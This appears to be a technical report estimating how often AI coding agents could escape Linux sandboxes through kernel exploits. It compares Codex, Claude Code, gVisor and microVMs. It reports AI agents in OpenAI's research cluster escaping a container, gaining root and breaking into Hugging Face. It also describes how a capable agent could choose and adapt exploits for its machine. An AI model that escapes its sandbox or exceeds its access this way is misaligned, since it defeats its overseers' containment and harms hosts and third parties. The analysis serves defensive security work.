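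Systems that follow new kernels closely also get new bugs early. Systems that stayed on older kernels never had Bad Epoll or Project Zero's Unix-socket bug, unless someone backported the faulty change. If Kim's account is correct, Fragnesia would also have reached users who update quickly before it reached others. Still, most of the famous bugs of 2026 were years old, which favours quick updates.

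### WSL2 and Docker Desktop

On Windows, many developers run coding agents in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs. It starts a small virtual machine with a kernel that Microsoft builds and that all installed Linux distributions normally share. Updating Ubuntu's packages inside WSL2 therefore doesn't update the kernel. The developer has to update WSL itself through Microsoft, then restart the virtual machine.

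Ubuntu's kernel advisories are misleading for somebody using Ubuntu in WSL2. The Copy Fail notice, for example, lists fixed versions of Ubuntu's kernel, which WSL2 doesn't run. Restarting into a new kernel is easier than on an ordinary Linux laptop because Windows can stay on. But the WSL2 virtual machine can keep running while a terminal or background program uses it, so a new kernel may not take effect for days.

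Taking over the WSL2 kernel gives an attacker control of the virtual machine, not of Windows. But by default, Linux programs in the virtual machine can read and write the user's Windows files and start Windows programs under the user's account. The separation may therefore do little to protect a developer whose source code and keys are in the virtual machine or in those Windows files.

Docker Desktop also runs its containers in a Linux virtual machine. On Mac and Linux, the virtual machine's kernel comes with the application, so the fix arrives when the developer updates Docker Desktop and restarts it. Restarting a container isn't enough, because it still uses the same kernel. On Windows, Docker Desktop usually runs on WSL2 and uses Microsoft's kernel, so updating Docker Desktop alone may leave the old kernel in place.

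A Linux developer with Docker Desktop has two kernels to update. An agent running in a terminal under bubblewrap uses the host's kernel, while an agent in a container uses the kernel of Docker Desktop's virtual machine. A new Docker Desktop version protects only the agent in the container.

### How long is the exposure window?

The exposure window is the time during which a working exploit is public and the machine still runs a vulnerable kernel. It can be split into three delays:

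exposure window = days from exploit to fixed package + days to install it + days to restart

The first number is negative if the package comes out before the exploit, as with DirtyClone on Ubuntu, and there may then be no window at all. Where the exploit came first, Debian 13 took between one day and about two weeks to release the package. Ubuntu took 20 days in one case and 26 in another, and Red Hat took five days for Copy Fail and more than 19 for GhostLock.

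| | Fixed package | Installation | Restart | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 day | Same day | 1 day | 2 days |
| Middle | 14 days | 1 day | 7 days | 22 days |
| High | 26 days | 4 days | 30 days | 60 days |

The low value is for a Debian user who restarted the day after the Copy Fail update. The middle value is based on a package delay between Debian's and Ubuntu's and a restart about once a week. The high value is for an Ubuntu user who turned off automatic updates and went a month without restarting. A neglected WSL2 or Docker Desktop installation could stay vulnerable for much longer.

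These windows can overlap, so adding them up for a year would exaggerate the exposure. An Ubuntu 24.04 machine with the newer kernel was open to at least one public root exploit for 34 days, from 29 April to 2 June, even if its owner restarted as soon as each package appeared. Adding the separate windows for Copy Fail and Dirty Frag would give 46 days. With Ubuntu's automatic stopgap for Copy Fail in place, the main window was the 26 days of Dirty Frag.

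The estimate also counts exposure from the day the exploit became public, but an attacker who can write an exploit from the fix could start earlier. For GhostLock, such an attacker could have started on 21 April. A Red Hat machine that still lacked the update on 27 July would then have been exposed for 97 days, although the exploit had been public for only 19 of them.

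## How likely is it that a confined process could break out?

On a randomly chosen day, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one public exploit would get a process out of Codex's default sandbox on a developer's machine. This estimate uses middle values for the number of new exploits, the share that work from inside the sandbox, and how long a machine stays exposed to each one. Extreme but possible values give estimates from 1% to 95%, depending mostly on how soon the machine starts running a fixed kernel.

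That 40% measures only one of four things that are easy to confuse: whether the kernel has an exploitable bug, known or not; whether a public exploit works on this machine today; whether the confined process will run it; and whether the attempt will succeed.

### A reachable bug has almost always existed

Standard Linux kernels contained the Dirty COW bug from 2007 to late 2016 and the GhostLock bug from 2011 to April 2026. A sandbox like Codex's would have let a command reach either one. If GhostLock was also exploitable on the older kernels, then at every point from 2007 to April 2026, an ordinary Linux machine had at least one bug that a confined process could have used to break out.

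Bug lifetimes suggest the same. The average lifetime matters more than the median for estimating how many flaws are present at once, because one bug that lasts twenty years is present on as many days as twenty bugs that last one year each. Qu found that use-after-free bugs survived 3.2 years on average and race conditions 5.1 years. Suppose developers add only ten exploitable flaws a year, about the rate in Hu and colleagues' collection, and each lasts 3.2 years. The kernel would then contain about 32 at any time. If a sandboxed process can reach a quarter of them, it can reach eight on average, and the chance that it can reach none at a given time is about 1 in 3,000.

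Only 158 of the 125,183 bugs Qu studied had CVE numbers, so these lifetimes mostly describe ordinary bugs. But the security flaws that Przymus and colleagues examined lasted even longer.

The figure of 32 now looks far too low. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a single automated run that found and validated 948 Linux flaws that let a local user gain extra privileges. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* reports that the mid-October run produced 2,300 candidates, reproduced 1,700 of them and ended with 948 working exploits against a stock desktop distribution. That total is about ten times the 90 hidden flaws that gVisor's list implied. A sandbox that blocked 99% of the 948 would still leave about nine.

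A shared-kernel sandbox has therefore depended on attackers not knowing about the bugs within their reach, or not having a working exploit for them.

### The chance that a public exploit works today

A simple model has three inputs: N, the number of new working exploits that become public each year; s, the share of them that work from inside the sandbox; and w, the exposure window in days.

An exploit is usable today if it appeared within the last w days, because the machine has already closed any older ones. About N × s usable exploits appear each year, so the average number open at once is

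m = N s w / 365

The actual number varies around this average. To find the chance that it is zero, divide the last w days into a large number n of very short intervals. Each has a chance of about m/n of bringing a new exploit. If the exploits appear independently, the chance that none of the intervals brings one is (1 − m/n) multiplied by itself n times, which approaches exp(−m) as the intervals get shorter. The chance that at least one exploit is open is therefore

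P = 1 − exp(−N s w / 365)

The examples below use N = 28, the number of kernel entries in gVisor's list for 2025.

| s | w (days) | Average number open | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.54 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 45 | 2.76 | 94% |

In the first row, exploits rarely overlap, so P is close to the average number open. In the last row, nearly three are open at a time, so fixing one usually leaves another open.

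*Analyses Of Two End-User Software Vulnerability Exposure Metrics* (2012) proposed a similar measure called "vulnerability free days" and estimated it for four web browsers by simulation. The quantity 1 − P applies the same idea to one machine and one sandbox. It excludes flaws without a usable public exploit, but it counts a flaw as open until the machine runs the fix, which can be well after the vendor releases it.

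### Results with the ranges from the record

The record gives about 10 to 30 new exploits a year, a share of a quarter to three-fifths for Codex's sandbox, and a window of 2 to 60 days, with a middle estimate of 22 days.

| | N | s | w (days) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0.25 | 2 | 1% |
| Middle | 20 | 0.4 | 22 | 38% |
| High | 30 | 0.6 | 60 | 95% |

The results in the low and high rows are unlikely because all three inputs would have to be at the same end of their ranges. For Claude Code's sandbox on a distribution that doesn't restrict user namespaces, s could plausibly be 0.7, which would raise the middle result to 57%.

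The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at their middle values.

| Input | Range | P |
|---|---|---|
| New exploits a year (N) | 10 to 30 | 21% to 51% |
| Share that work from the sandbox (s) | 0.25 to 0.6 | 26% to 51% |
| Exposure window (w) | 2 to 60 days | 4% to 73% |

The formula multiplies the three inputs, so halving any of them has the same effect, but the exposure window changes the result most because it has the widest range. A developer who restarts after one day instead of seven cuts the window from 22 days to 16, and P from 38% to 30%. If the distribution also releases a fixed package within a day, the window falls to three days and P to 6%.

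N is the input most likely to leave its range soon. gVisor's chart shows about 42 for 2026, apparently a full-year projection that includes a few flaws outside the kernel. That would put P at 64%. OpenAI's 948 exploits don't count towards N unless somebody publishes them or writes their own exploits for the same flaws. But Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the flaws were being discussed publicly. If one in ten of the 948 flaws got a public exploit within a year, N would rise from 20 to about 115 and P to 94%. The run also generated patches for all of them, so N could later fall if maintainers apply those patches and few new flaws replace the old ones.

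### Clusters, kernel builds and long delays

The model assumes that exploits are independent, but they tend to come in groups. Copy Fail and Dirty Frag provide a small check on this assumption. The formula predicts that their windows on Ubuntu 24.04 would together cover about 12% of the year. The windows overlapped and covered only 34 days, or 9%.

The difference can be larger if one update fixes several flaws. Suppose exploits always came in groups of three and a single update fixed each group. P in the middle case would fall from 38% to 15% if the sandbox blocked either all three exploits in a group or none, and to 27% if the three used unrelated parts of the kernel.

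Flaws in the same part of the kernel also tend to be reachable or blocked together. Codex's rule against network sockets, for example, should block nearly all of the packet-scheduling flaws that were so common in gVisor's list for 2025. The share of a given year's flaws that a confined process can reach therefore depends heavily on which part of the kernel researchers were searching.

Clusters can also lengthen the window. Feutrill, Roughan and colleagues (2020), in *A queueing solution to reduce delay in processing of disclosed vulnerabilities*, found that bursts of new vulnerabilities delayed their assessment. For more than 40% of vulnerabilities, assessment took longer than the median time to an exploit. If distributions' kernel teams fall behind in the same way, w rises when N does. The model leaves out this possibility because it treats w and N as unrelated.

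Some public exploits work only on one kernel build. Linux Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit* describes one for CentOS Stream 9 with hard-coded offsets (distances between pieces of kernel code). Offsets differ between builds, so the exploit would probably crash or do nothing on another distribution. If only half of all public exploits ran unchanged on a developer's kernel, P would fall from 38% to 21%. It would fall much less for an attacker willing to adapt the exploits, which Shehada and Qian's agent did cheaply on Android.

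The formula holds however much the window varies from one exploit to the next, as long as w is the average. The 22 days are a typical wait, and a few very long waits would raise the average and therefore P. If nine windows in ten lasted 22 days and the tenth lasted 180, the average would be 38 days and P would be 56%. Shehada and Qian found waits that long on phones, with kernel fixes reaching Pixel phones a median of 181 days after developers published them.

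Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) studied 4,410 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. The gaps between discoveries and the times to a fix both had far more extreme values than they would if the chance of a discovery or a fix were the same every day. They also prove that such delays make good and bad periods persist, so one year's record can be a poor guide to the next. Their data stop when a project fixes its code and so exclude delays by distributions or users, but those delays are unlikely to make the waits more regular.

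Together, these corrections don't clearly raise or lower the 38% figure. Clusters and differences between builds could easily halve it, but a few neglected updates could raise it by about as much.

### Why P is not a yearly chance of compromise

P is the share of time during which at least one usable public exploit is open. If P is 38%, there is a 38% chance that one is open when a process starts on a random day. P doesn't measure the share of developers who lose control of their machines each year, because most developers never run a program that tries to break out.

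The chance that an exploit is open at some point during a longer period is much higher. For a period of L days, it is

1 − exp(−N s (w + L) / 365)

because an exploit counts if it appeared during the period or in the w days before it. With the middle values, this gives 68% for a month and more than 99.9% for a year. A process that runs for a few minutes faces something close to P, while one that can wait for months will almost certainly get an opportunity.

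P can also be the same in two years with very different numbers of openings. If AI quadrupled N to 80 while distributions and developers cut the window to five and a half days, P would still be 38%, but the sandbox would have 32 new openings a year instead of eight. Yun and colleagues found a similar effect in their model. When they quadrupled the rates of new flaws, attacks and patching, the average number of open flaws stayed the same, but successful attacks rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When they left patching at its original rate, successful attacks rose to 13.23.

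P also counts every open day equally. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) instead estimates a daily risk that falls as a flaw gets older. At one of its recommended settings, the risk on day 90 is about a tenth of that on day 1. Total risk then grows with the square root of the time a machine takes to update, so taking four times as long only doubles the risk.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite result by assuming that each attacker attracts others, so the number of attackers grows exponentially while a flaw stays open. If it grows faster than defenders find and patch flaws, the expected number of attacks has no upper limit, because a few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract enormous numbers of attackers. No real machine faces infinitely many attackers, and a second version of the model lets interest fade. The falling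 risk looks more realistic for most flaws, since it was fitted to CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Still, a neglected machine can be in serious danger if an old exploit is added to a popular attack tool.

### An accident, a malicious package and a capable agent

A badly written test can trigger a kernel bug by chance, as Kellermann's log server did with Dirty Pipe, and might cause a crash or damage a file. Getting root usually takes a long series of exact steps, so an accidental takeover is extremely unlikely whatever the value of P. For accidents, the sandbox's ordinary file and network rules matter far more than kernel bugs.

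A malicious package's chance of breaking out depends on which exploits its author included. If it contains one exploit chosen at random from the past year, there is only about a 2% chance, with the middle values, that the vulnerability is still open and the exploit works from the sandbox. If it always contains the newest public exploit, the chance is about 28%. The chance reaches the full 38% only if the package carries every recent exploit and picks the right one. Its author must also have prepared for the developer's kernel build and for the sandbox.

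An exploit attempt can fail, and nearly all GhostLock attempts would fail on a kernel with stack randomisation. But kernel defences are generally weak. Hu and colleagues judged 31 of the 51 they studied insecure, because attackers can bypass them or because they are obsolete.

Suppose a developer runs one malicious package every ten years, and one in ten of those packages carries the newest kernel exploit. With a 28% chance that the exploit is usable and an 80% chance that it succeeds, the yearly chance of an escape through the kernel is about 0.2%. The first two numbers are invented, and no good measurements exist for either. The example illustrates that escapes can be rare even when a sandbox is exploitable more than a third of the time.

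A capable agent that is trying to escape is much more dangerous because it can choose an exploit for the machine it is on. It can check the kernel version, look for fixes that the machine lacks and adapt an attack to the sandbox's filter. Codex's network block stops a command from downloading an exploit, but the model can write one itself. For such an agent, the window opens when the fix becomes public. For Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and GhostLock, that was an average of 36 days before a public exploit appeared. Adding those 36 days to the 22-day window raises P from 38% to 72%, which still leaves out fixes that never get a public exploit.

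Models can do much of this work. *ExploitGym* tests whether they can turn an input that triggers a known flaw into a working exploit. Its 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of them and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote root exploits for Linux without human help, and in one case combined four flaws to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. OpenAI's later run turned more than half of the flaws it reproduced into working exploits. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's agents have used a kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, in a real incident.

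An agent that can find new bugs doesn't have to wait for a public fix or exploit. A reachable bug has almost always existed, so the main limits are the agent's skill, time and budget. OpenAI's run cost about $1,280 per exploit, which is little for a determined attacker but a lot to spend unnoticed in one coding session. That run also allowed testing on machines where a crash didn't matter. An agent confined to a developer's laptop usually has only that laptop to practise on, and a few unexplained crashes might lead the developer to investigate.

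## How often do real escapes go through the kernel?

As far as anyone has reported, real escapes rarely go through the kernel, even though on a typical day there is roughly a 40% chance that some public exploit would work from Codex's sandbox. The best-documented escape of AI agents through a host kernel took place in OpenAI's research cluster, not on a developer's machine. Most escapes that researchers have demonstrated on coding agents needed no kernel bug.

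### The US government's catalogue

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists flaws that attackers have used. A 2025 snapshot had 1,394 entries, for products ranging from mail servers to browsers. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* reports that by late August 2026 more than two dozen entries concerned the Linux kernel, which is roughly 2% of the 2025 total.

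The table leaves out six of these entries because they have little to do with sandboxes. LinuxSecurity's *Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2025* describes seven kernel flaws that CISA added that year, four of which involve a malicious USB device. CISA added nine more in 2026. Going by The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Three Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026), two of those nine let an attacker crash the machine or expose or corrupt data, but not gain privileges. Where the date of a fix is unclear, the table measures the delay from the year in the flaw's CVE number.

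| Year listed | Privilege-escalation entries | Shortest delay from fix to listing | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | At least 4 | 2 months (Dirty Pipe) | 9 years (CVE-2013-2094) |
| 2023 | At least 2 | 9 years (CVE-2014-0196) | 12 years (CVE-2010-3904) |
| 2024 | At least 2 | 4 months (CVE-2024-1086) | 7 years (CVE-2017-1000253) |
| 2025 | 3 | A few months (CVE-2025-38352) | 4 years (CVE-2021-22555) |
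| 2026 | 7 | 1 month (Copy Fail) | 7 years (CVE-2018-14634) |

Tenable's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)* gives the dates of the entries for Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe, CVE-2024-1086 and Copy Fail. The other two entries for 2022 come from two thrunt entries, both titled *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*. Premiere PC's *Kernel vulnerabilities* reproduces CISA's wording for 2026. The table and the USB flaws together account for only 20 of the kernel entries that existed in late August 2026, so at least five are missing, most likely from 2022 to 2024. The rise from three entries in 2025 to seven in 2026 is more reliable, although three of the seven are flaws from 2018 and 2022.

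The delays don't show when attackers began to use a flaw. Attackers were using Dirty COW in 2016, but CISA listed it only in March 2022, because the catalogue didn't exist until 3 November 2021. It opened with 287 retrospective entries, according to the website AI Analytics. CISA later added two other old kernel flaws, although there were no public reports of malicious use (SecurityWeek, *CISA*).

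Flaws fixed after the catalogue opened are a better guide, and the delay between fix and listing varies widely among them. CISA listed Copy Fail a month after the fix and two days after the exploit came out. It listed CVE-2024-1086, the firewall bug, four months after the fix, which *CISA warns of actively exploited Linux privilege elevation flaw* dates to January 2024. Fragnesia took about five months. *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws in Microsoft, Linux and Citrix* (Poireault, 2026) reports a batch of six listed on 26 August. The Linux flaw among them, apparently CVE-2022-0995, had been fixed more than four years earlier.

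### CVE-2022-0492, four years after its fix

An entry in the catalogue means that somebody used a flaw, but not necessarily to escape a sandbox. Often an attacker has already broken into a server through a faulty web application and needs a kernel exploit to get from that application's account to root. In its entry for Fragnesia, CISA mentions combining it with two flaws in PHP, a language for web applications. FORSMILE's *【緊急】Linuxカーネル「Fragnesia」CVE-2026-46300* (2026) points out that CISA doesn't say any real attack did so. CISA also links CVE-2024-1086 and CVE-2017-1000253 to ransomware, again without mentioning a sandbox.

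CVE-2022-0492 is more relevant because it breaks the boundary between a container and its host. The flaw is in control groups, which the kernel uses to limit and track the resources used by groups of processes. In the older version of this feature, the kernel can run a chosen program as root on the host when a group's processes have finished. The kernel failed to check whether whoever chose the program was allowed to. An attacker can exploit a missing check like this without corrupting memory or winning a race condition.

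Developers fixed the flaw in 2022, and exploit code has been public since 2023, according to Field Effect's *Linux container escape flaw exploited* (2026). CISA listed the flaw on 2 June 2026. Three days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) warned that attackers were using it to escape from containers. The Singapore notice names no victims and cites CISA among its references, so it may not be independent evidence. If the notice is right, some machines still lacked the fix after four years, far longer than the exposure estimate's high value of 60 days.

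Field Effect says SELinux, AppArmor or seccomp prevents the container escape. Docker's default seccomp filter should prevent it, because it stops a process from creating the namespaces the escape needs. Codex's filter has no such rule, so a confined command on an old, unpatched machine might still have reached the flaw.

The seven entries from 2026 also provide a small check on how well the agents' sandboxes block the flaws that attackers actually use. Judging by the flaws' preconditions, Codex's block on network and other unusual sockets would have kept a command from reaching four of them: Copy Fail, Fragnesia, the bridge-firewall bug and CVE-2026-53362. CVE-2018-14634 depends on a setuid program, so no_new_privs should stop an attacker from using it to gain root. That leaves one or two of the seven usable: CVE-2022-0995, which is in the code for notification pipes, and, on machines that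 allow a new user namespace, CVE-2022-0492. This is slightly better than the quarter to three-fifths estimated for public exploits in general. In Claude Code's sandbox, on a distribution that doesn't restrict user namespaces, as many as six of the seven could have been reachable.

### The kernel exploit in OpenAI's cluster

One of the seven entries may be in the catalogue only because AI agents exploited the flaw. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how, on 19 July 2026, agents in a sandboxed research environment adapted a public exploit for CVE-2026-53362, escaped a container and gained root on its host, then reached other parts of the connected environment. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on 27 August, and SecurityWeek found no other reports of its use.

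This flaw is in the kernel's code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol. According to *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (Paganini, 2026), a local attacker needs to be able to create UDP sockets to exploit it. Many programs use these ordinary network sockets.

The same agents also got around security without attacking the kernel. Earlier in July, they had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI says the kernel exploit played no part. They used application flaws and stolen credentials, and became root on one of Hugging Face's production machines through Kubernetes permissions. After the incident, OpenAI required all workloads in the affected research environment to run in microVMs, small virtual machines with their own kernels.

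In a case involving Claude Cowork, a root exploit against the guest kernel (the one inside the virtual machine) was one link in a longer chain. Such an exploit doesn't reach the host by itself.

### What Pillar found in four coding tools

Pillar Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, spent several months looking for ways out of the sandboxes of four coding tools. It examined Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Google's development environment Antigravity, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven findings, none of which appears to involve a kernel bug.

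In most of the findings, a program outside the sandbox acts on a file the agent has written. Claude Code protects shell startup files and git hooks because of the same danger. A developer's editor has many helpers that read project files to find the right version of Python, check the state of the Git repository and run tasks that the project defines. The kernel still enforces every sandbox rule correctly, because the sandbox allowed the agent to write the file and never confined the helper.

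Cohen and colleagues say that almost every case followed this pattern. Sorted more strictly, four of the seven did:

| What went wrong | Findings | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted program ran or loaded something the agent had written | Three in Cursor, one in Antigravity | Cursor fixed all three; Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| A privileged background service did work for the confined agent | One, affecting Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Fixed, with a published advisory |
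| The tool approved a command by its name without considering its arguments | One in Codex CLI | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug |
| The sandbox allowed everything except a list of known dangers, and the list was incomplete | One in Antigravity on macOS | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |

Google called both Antigravity reports valid and praised their quality, but it considered the flaws difficult to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. That is a reasonable argument for fixing other flaws first, but a weak one for relying on the sandbox. Hidden instructions in other people's repositories are among the main threats the sandbox is meant to protect against, and developers open such repositories every day.

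The background service in the second row was Docker's, which programs normally contact through a Unix socket. Codex's seccomp filter deliberately allows Unix sockets, while Claude Code's optional filter blocks them. Claude Code's filter therefore does more to block this route, even though it protects less of the kernel. Comparing sandboxes only by kernel exposure would miss this difference.

Pillar's results show that these routes exist but don't measure how often attackers use them. Its researchers looked for misplaced trust between programs, which the company's product also monitors. Kernel specialists given the same time and tools would probably have found kernel exploits. Still, Pillar found usable flaws in all four products without needing kernel expertise.

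### Are kernel escapes rare, or just hard to see?

The example in the previous section gave each developer a yearly chance of about 0.2% that a malicious package would escape through the kernel. Among a million developers, that would mean 2,000 escapes a year, but none of the incidents described here took place on a developer's own machine. The comparison proves little because two of the numbers behind the 0.2% were invented. Still, the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

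One explanation is that attackers have easier options. Changing a project file takes almost no effort and can give an attacker the developer's full access. A kernel exploit has to suit the machine's kernel, may crash it, and takes skill or money to write. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $1.2 million on the 948 exploits from its automated search. Anthropic's experience with its failed proxy also supports this explanation.

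The other explanation is that kernel exploits leave little evidence. A bug like Fragnesia changes only the cached copy of a file, and a restart removes that copy and the evidence with it. Clearing the page cache has the same effect, and the Linux company CloudLinux recommends doing this after protecting the machine, according to Help Net Security's *Fragnesia*. An attacker who becomes root can also delete logs, and a failed attempt may look like an ordinary crash.

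In May 2026, Microsoft had no evidence that anyone was exploiting Fragnesia. CISA listed it as exploited in October, without saying when the attacks happened, who carried them out or how many there were. Attackers may have started using it over the summer, or they may already have been using it unnoticed in May.

OpenAI's incident is more informative, because investigators later reconstructed what the agents had done. The investigation began with an alert about unusual activity involving account permissions, not the kernel exploit. If the agents had gained root and done nothing else conspicuous, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out. This suggests that defenders often notice an escape by its consequences and may never learn that a kernel bug was involved, so a case recorded as "stolen credentials" could have begun with one.

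Poor evidence could easily hide a few kernel escapes, or even a few dozen. It is harder to believe that thousands of developers' machines are taken over through the kernel every year without anyone finding out, because thieves use or sell what they steal and some victims investigate thoroughly. The low count is mostly what one would expect if attackers seldom need to exploit the kernel.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if the makers of coding agents confined every helper that reads project files and blocked access to privileged background services. If attackers have been avoiding the kernel because these other routes were easier, the number of kernel escapes should rise, starting with the attackers who have the most skill or the best AI models. If kernel escapes are already common but unseen, closing the other routes should change their number much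 less. Reports of them would rise when investigators got better at examining memory and crashes, even if nobody changed a sandbox.

Android offers a partial test of the idea that attackers turn to the kernel when they have fewer alternatives, because an ordinary Android app has no project files that a trusted editor will act on. In September 2025 Google fixed CVE-2025-38352, a race condition in the kernel's timers, on Android after reports of what LinuxSecurity calls "limited, targeted exploitation". The exploitation supports that idea, and the word "limited" suggests that many attackers gave up or chose other victims, presumably because a working kernel exploit was expensive.

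The cost of developing a kernel exploit is now falling. At OpenAI's average cost per exploit, a criminal group could afford one for a single valuable target, and adapting a published exploit costs even less. Kernel escapes from coding agents' sandboxes are likely to become more common as the agents' makers fix flaws like the ones Pillar found, unless kernel updates reach developers' machines faster than they did in 2026.

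## Do gVisor and virtual machines have a better record?

Yes, but the gap is smaller than gVisor's own figures suggest. Of the working exploits published in 2026, about two to five times as many would have let a process escape Codex's sandbox as would have let one escape a promptly updated virtual machine. gVisor's record looks even better than that of virtual machines, but it is based on fewer cases.

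### Where a kernel exploit stops

Suppose a test run tries to exploit GhostLock, the flaw in the kernel's locks, from inside gVisor. Its system calls go to the Sentry, a program that does the work of a kernel but runs on the host as an ordinary process. The Sentry has its own memory management, file systems and network code, written from scratch in Go. It makes some system calls to the host when it needs something, but gVisor never passes a sandboxed program's call through. The exploit therefore doesn't reach the faulty Linux code.

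To escape, the attacker first needs a flaw in the Sentry that lets them run code in its process. A seccomp filter and namespaces confine that process, so the attacker then needs a host-kernel flaw they can reach through the system calls the filter allows. Edera sells a competing product, but its *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* is right that the Sentry still shares the host's kernel.

In a virtual machine, the exploit takes over only the guest's kernel, as in the Claude Cowork case. Exploiting a bug like Copy Fail alters the guest's cached files but not the host's. E2B, which runs agents' code in virtual machines, had also built its guest kernel without the encryption feature that Copy Fail needs.

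The second flaw can be in the host kernel or in the virtual machine monitor. On Linux, a part of the host kernel called KVM runs the guest on the processor, while the monitor, an ordinary program, imitates disks and network cards. A flaw in KVM, or in other host kernel code that handles the guest's data, can give an attacker control of the host directly, while a flaw in the monitor gives them control of one process. *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (antiTree, 2026) reports that Firecracker, Amazon's monitor for microVMs, starts through a helper that confines it to its own folder and namespaces and removes its privileges. An attacker who takes over Firecracker would normally need a third flaw to control the host.

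### What gVisor's 96% measures

gVisor's developers, who chose the entries themselves, mark 105 of the 109 flaws on their list, or 96%, as "defended". Perot and Chen (2026), in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, cite this record when they describe gVisor's security as "empirically-equivalent" to that of virtual machines.

"Defended" usually means that a program in a gVisor container could not use the flaw to take over the machine running the container. On Google's Kubernetes service, that machine is a virtual machine, so most entries concern an escape to a guest system, not the physical host. The list includes no results from running exploits, so the labels are presumably based on how gVisor works. That basis is good enough for most kernel flaws, because an attacker can't exploit code that never runs. But for a flaw in an ordinary program such as curl, gVisor only limits what an attacker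 can do after taking over the program.

Of the four undefended entries, one is a race condition in the container launcher `runc`, and gVisor's own launcher handled file paths in a similar way. Another is Retbleed, a processor flaw that leaks memory. The other two are in software for using graphics processors from containers. According to gVisor, a virtual machine would have stopped the two graphics flaws but not the other two. If it had also stopped everything else on the list except Januscape, the escape from KVM, it would have stopped 106 of the 109 entries, or 97%. Perot and Chen's claim therefore holds for this list.

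It is an easy test for gVisor, though, because nearly all the flaws are in software that gVisor replaces or contains. Januscape is the only virtual machine flaw on the list, and gVisor's own published flaws don't seem to be included. The list also doesn't compare gVisor with a well-filtered container, which would have blocked many of the same firewall and packet-scheduling bugs. The share estimated for Codex's sandbox is about 6 to 15 times gVisor's 4%, but the two figures come from different samples.

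### Five sandboxes for AI agents

George Andronchik and Pavel Lokhmakov compared five products more directly in *AI Code Sandboxes*. They installed each with its default settings on the same Linux server, then ran a program inside each sandbox that tried 14 kernel entry points linked to past exploits, including io_uring, user namespaces and the device file for KVM. They also counted the "escape-class" flaws published in the two years to May 2026. A flaw is escape-class if it could let code cross to the host, even if nobody had built a complete exploit.

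| Product | Isolation | Entry points reachable, of 14 | Escape-class flaws in two years | Age of the isolation software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | gVisor | 5 | 0 | Current |
| E2B, self-hosted | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 7 | 2 | 399 days |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 11 | 0 | Updated every one to three months |
| Daytona | Container (`runc`) | 11 | 4 | Current |
| arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | 1 | More than 471 days |

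The entry-point counts are a poor guide to how exposed the host is. A program in microsandbox and a program in Daytona both reached 11 entry points, but the microsandbox program was calling its guest's kernel and the Daytona program was calling the host's. The number of different system calls that each product made to the host during the same Python workload is a better guide. Cloud Hypervisor made 8, Firecracker 13, libkrun 25, gVisor 41 and Daytona's container 62.

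Daytona's result doesn't apply to Docker's default settings, because Daytona's code starts every container in privileged mode, which turns off the usual seccomp filter and AppArmor profile. The filter would have blocked at least three of the 11 entry points, including `bpf`, `keyctl` and the creation of user namespaces. A program in Daytona could also read the host's exact kernel version, which would help a capable agent choose an exploit. The other four products hid the version. The study didn't test bubblewrap or any coding agent's built-in sandbox.

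The escape-class column makes containers look better than they are. It counts four flaws in `runc` but none in the shared Linux kernel, which received about 3,500 CVE numbers in the same period.

The last column shows how long each product had gone without changing its isolation software, which ranged from 0 to more than 471 days. arrakis had skipped 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, two of which fixed serious flaws. The column doesn't measure how long a product had lacked an available fix. The fix for Cloud Hypervisor's escape-class flaw was only a week old when Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked, while self-hosted E2B had lacked a fix for a Firecracker flaw for at least 44 days. But neither arrakis nor self-hosted E2B regularly updated its isolation software, so those delays were likely to grow.

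gVisor shipped the fixes for its four most recent flaws in the study between 165 and 458 days before the flaws got CVE numbers. This protected people who updated regularly, but it gave everyone else no warning that the fixes mattered.

### Escapes from virtual machines in 2026

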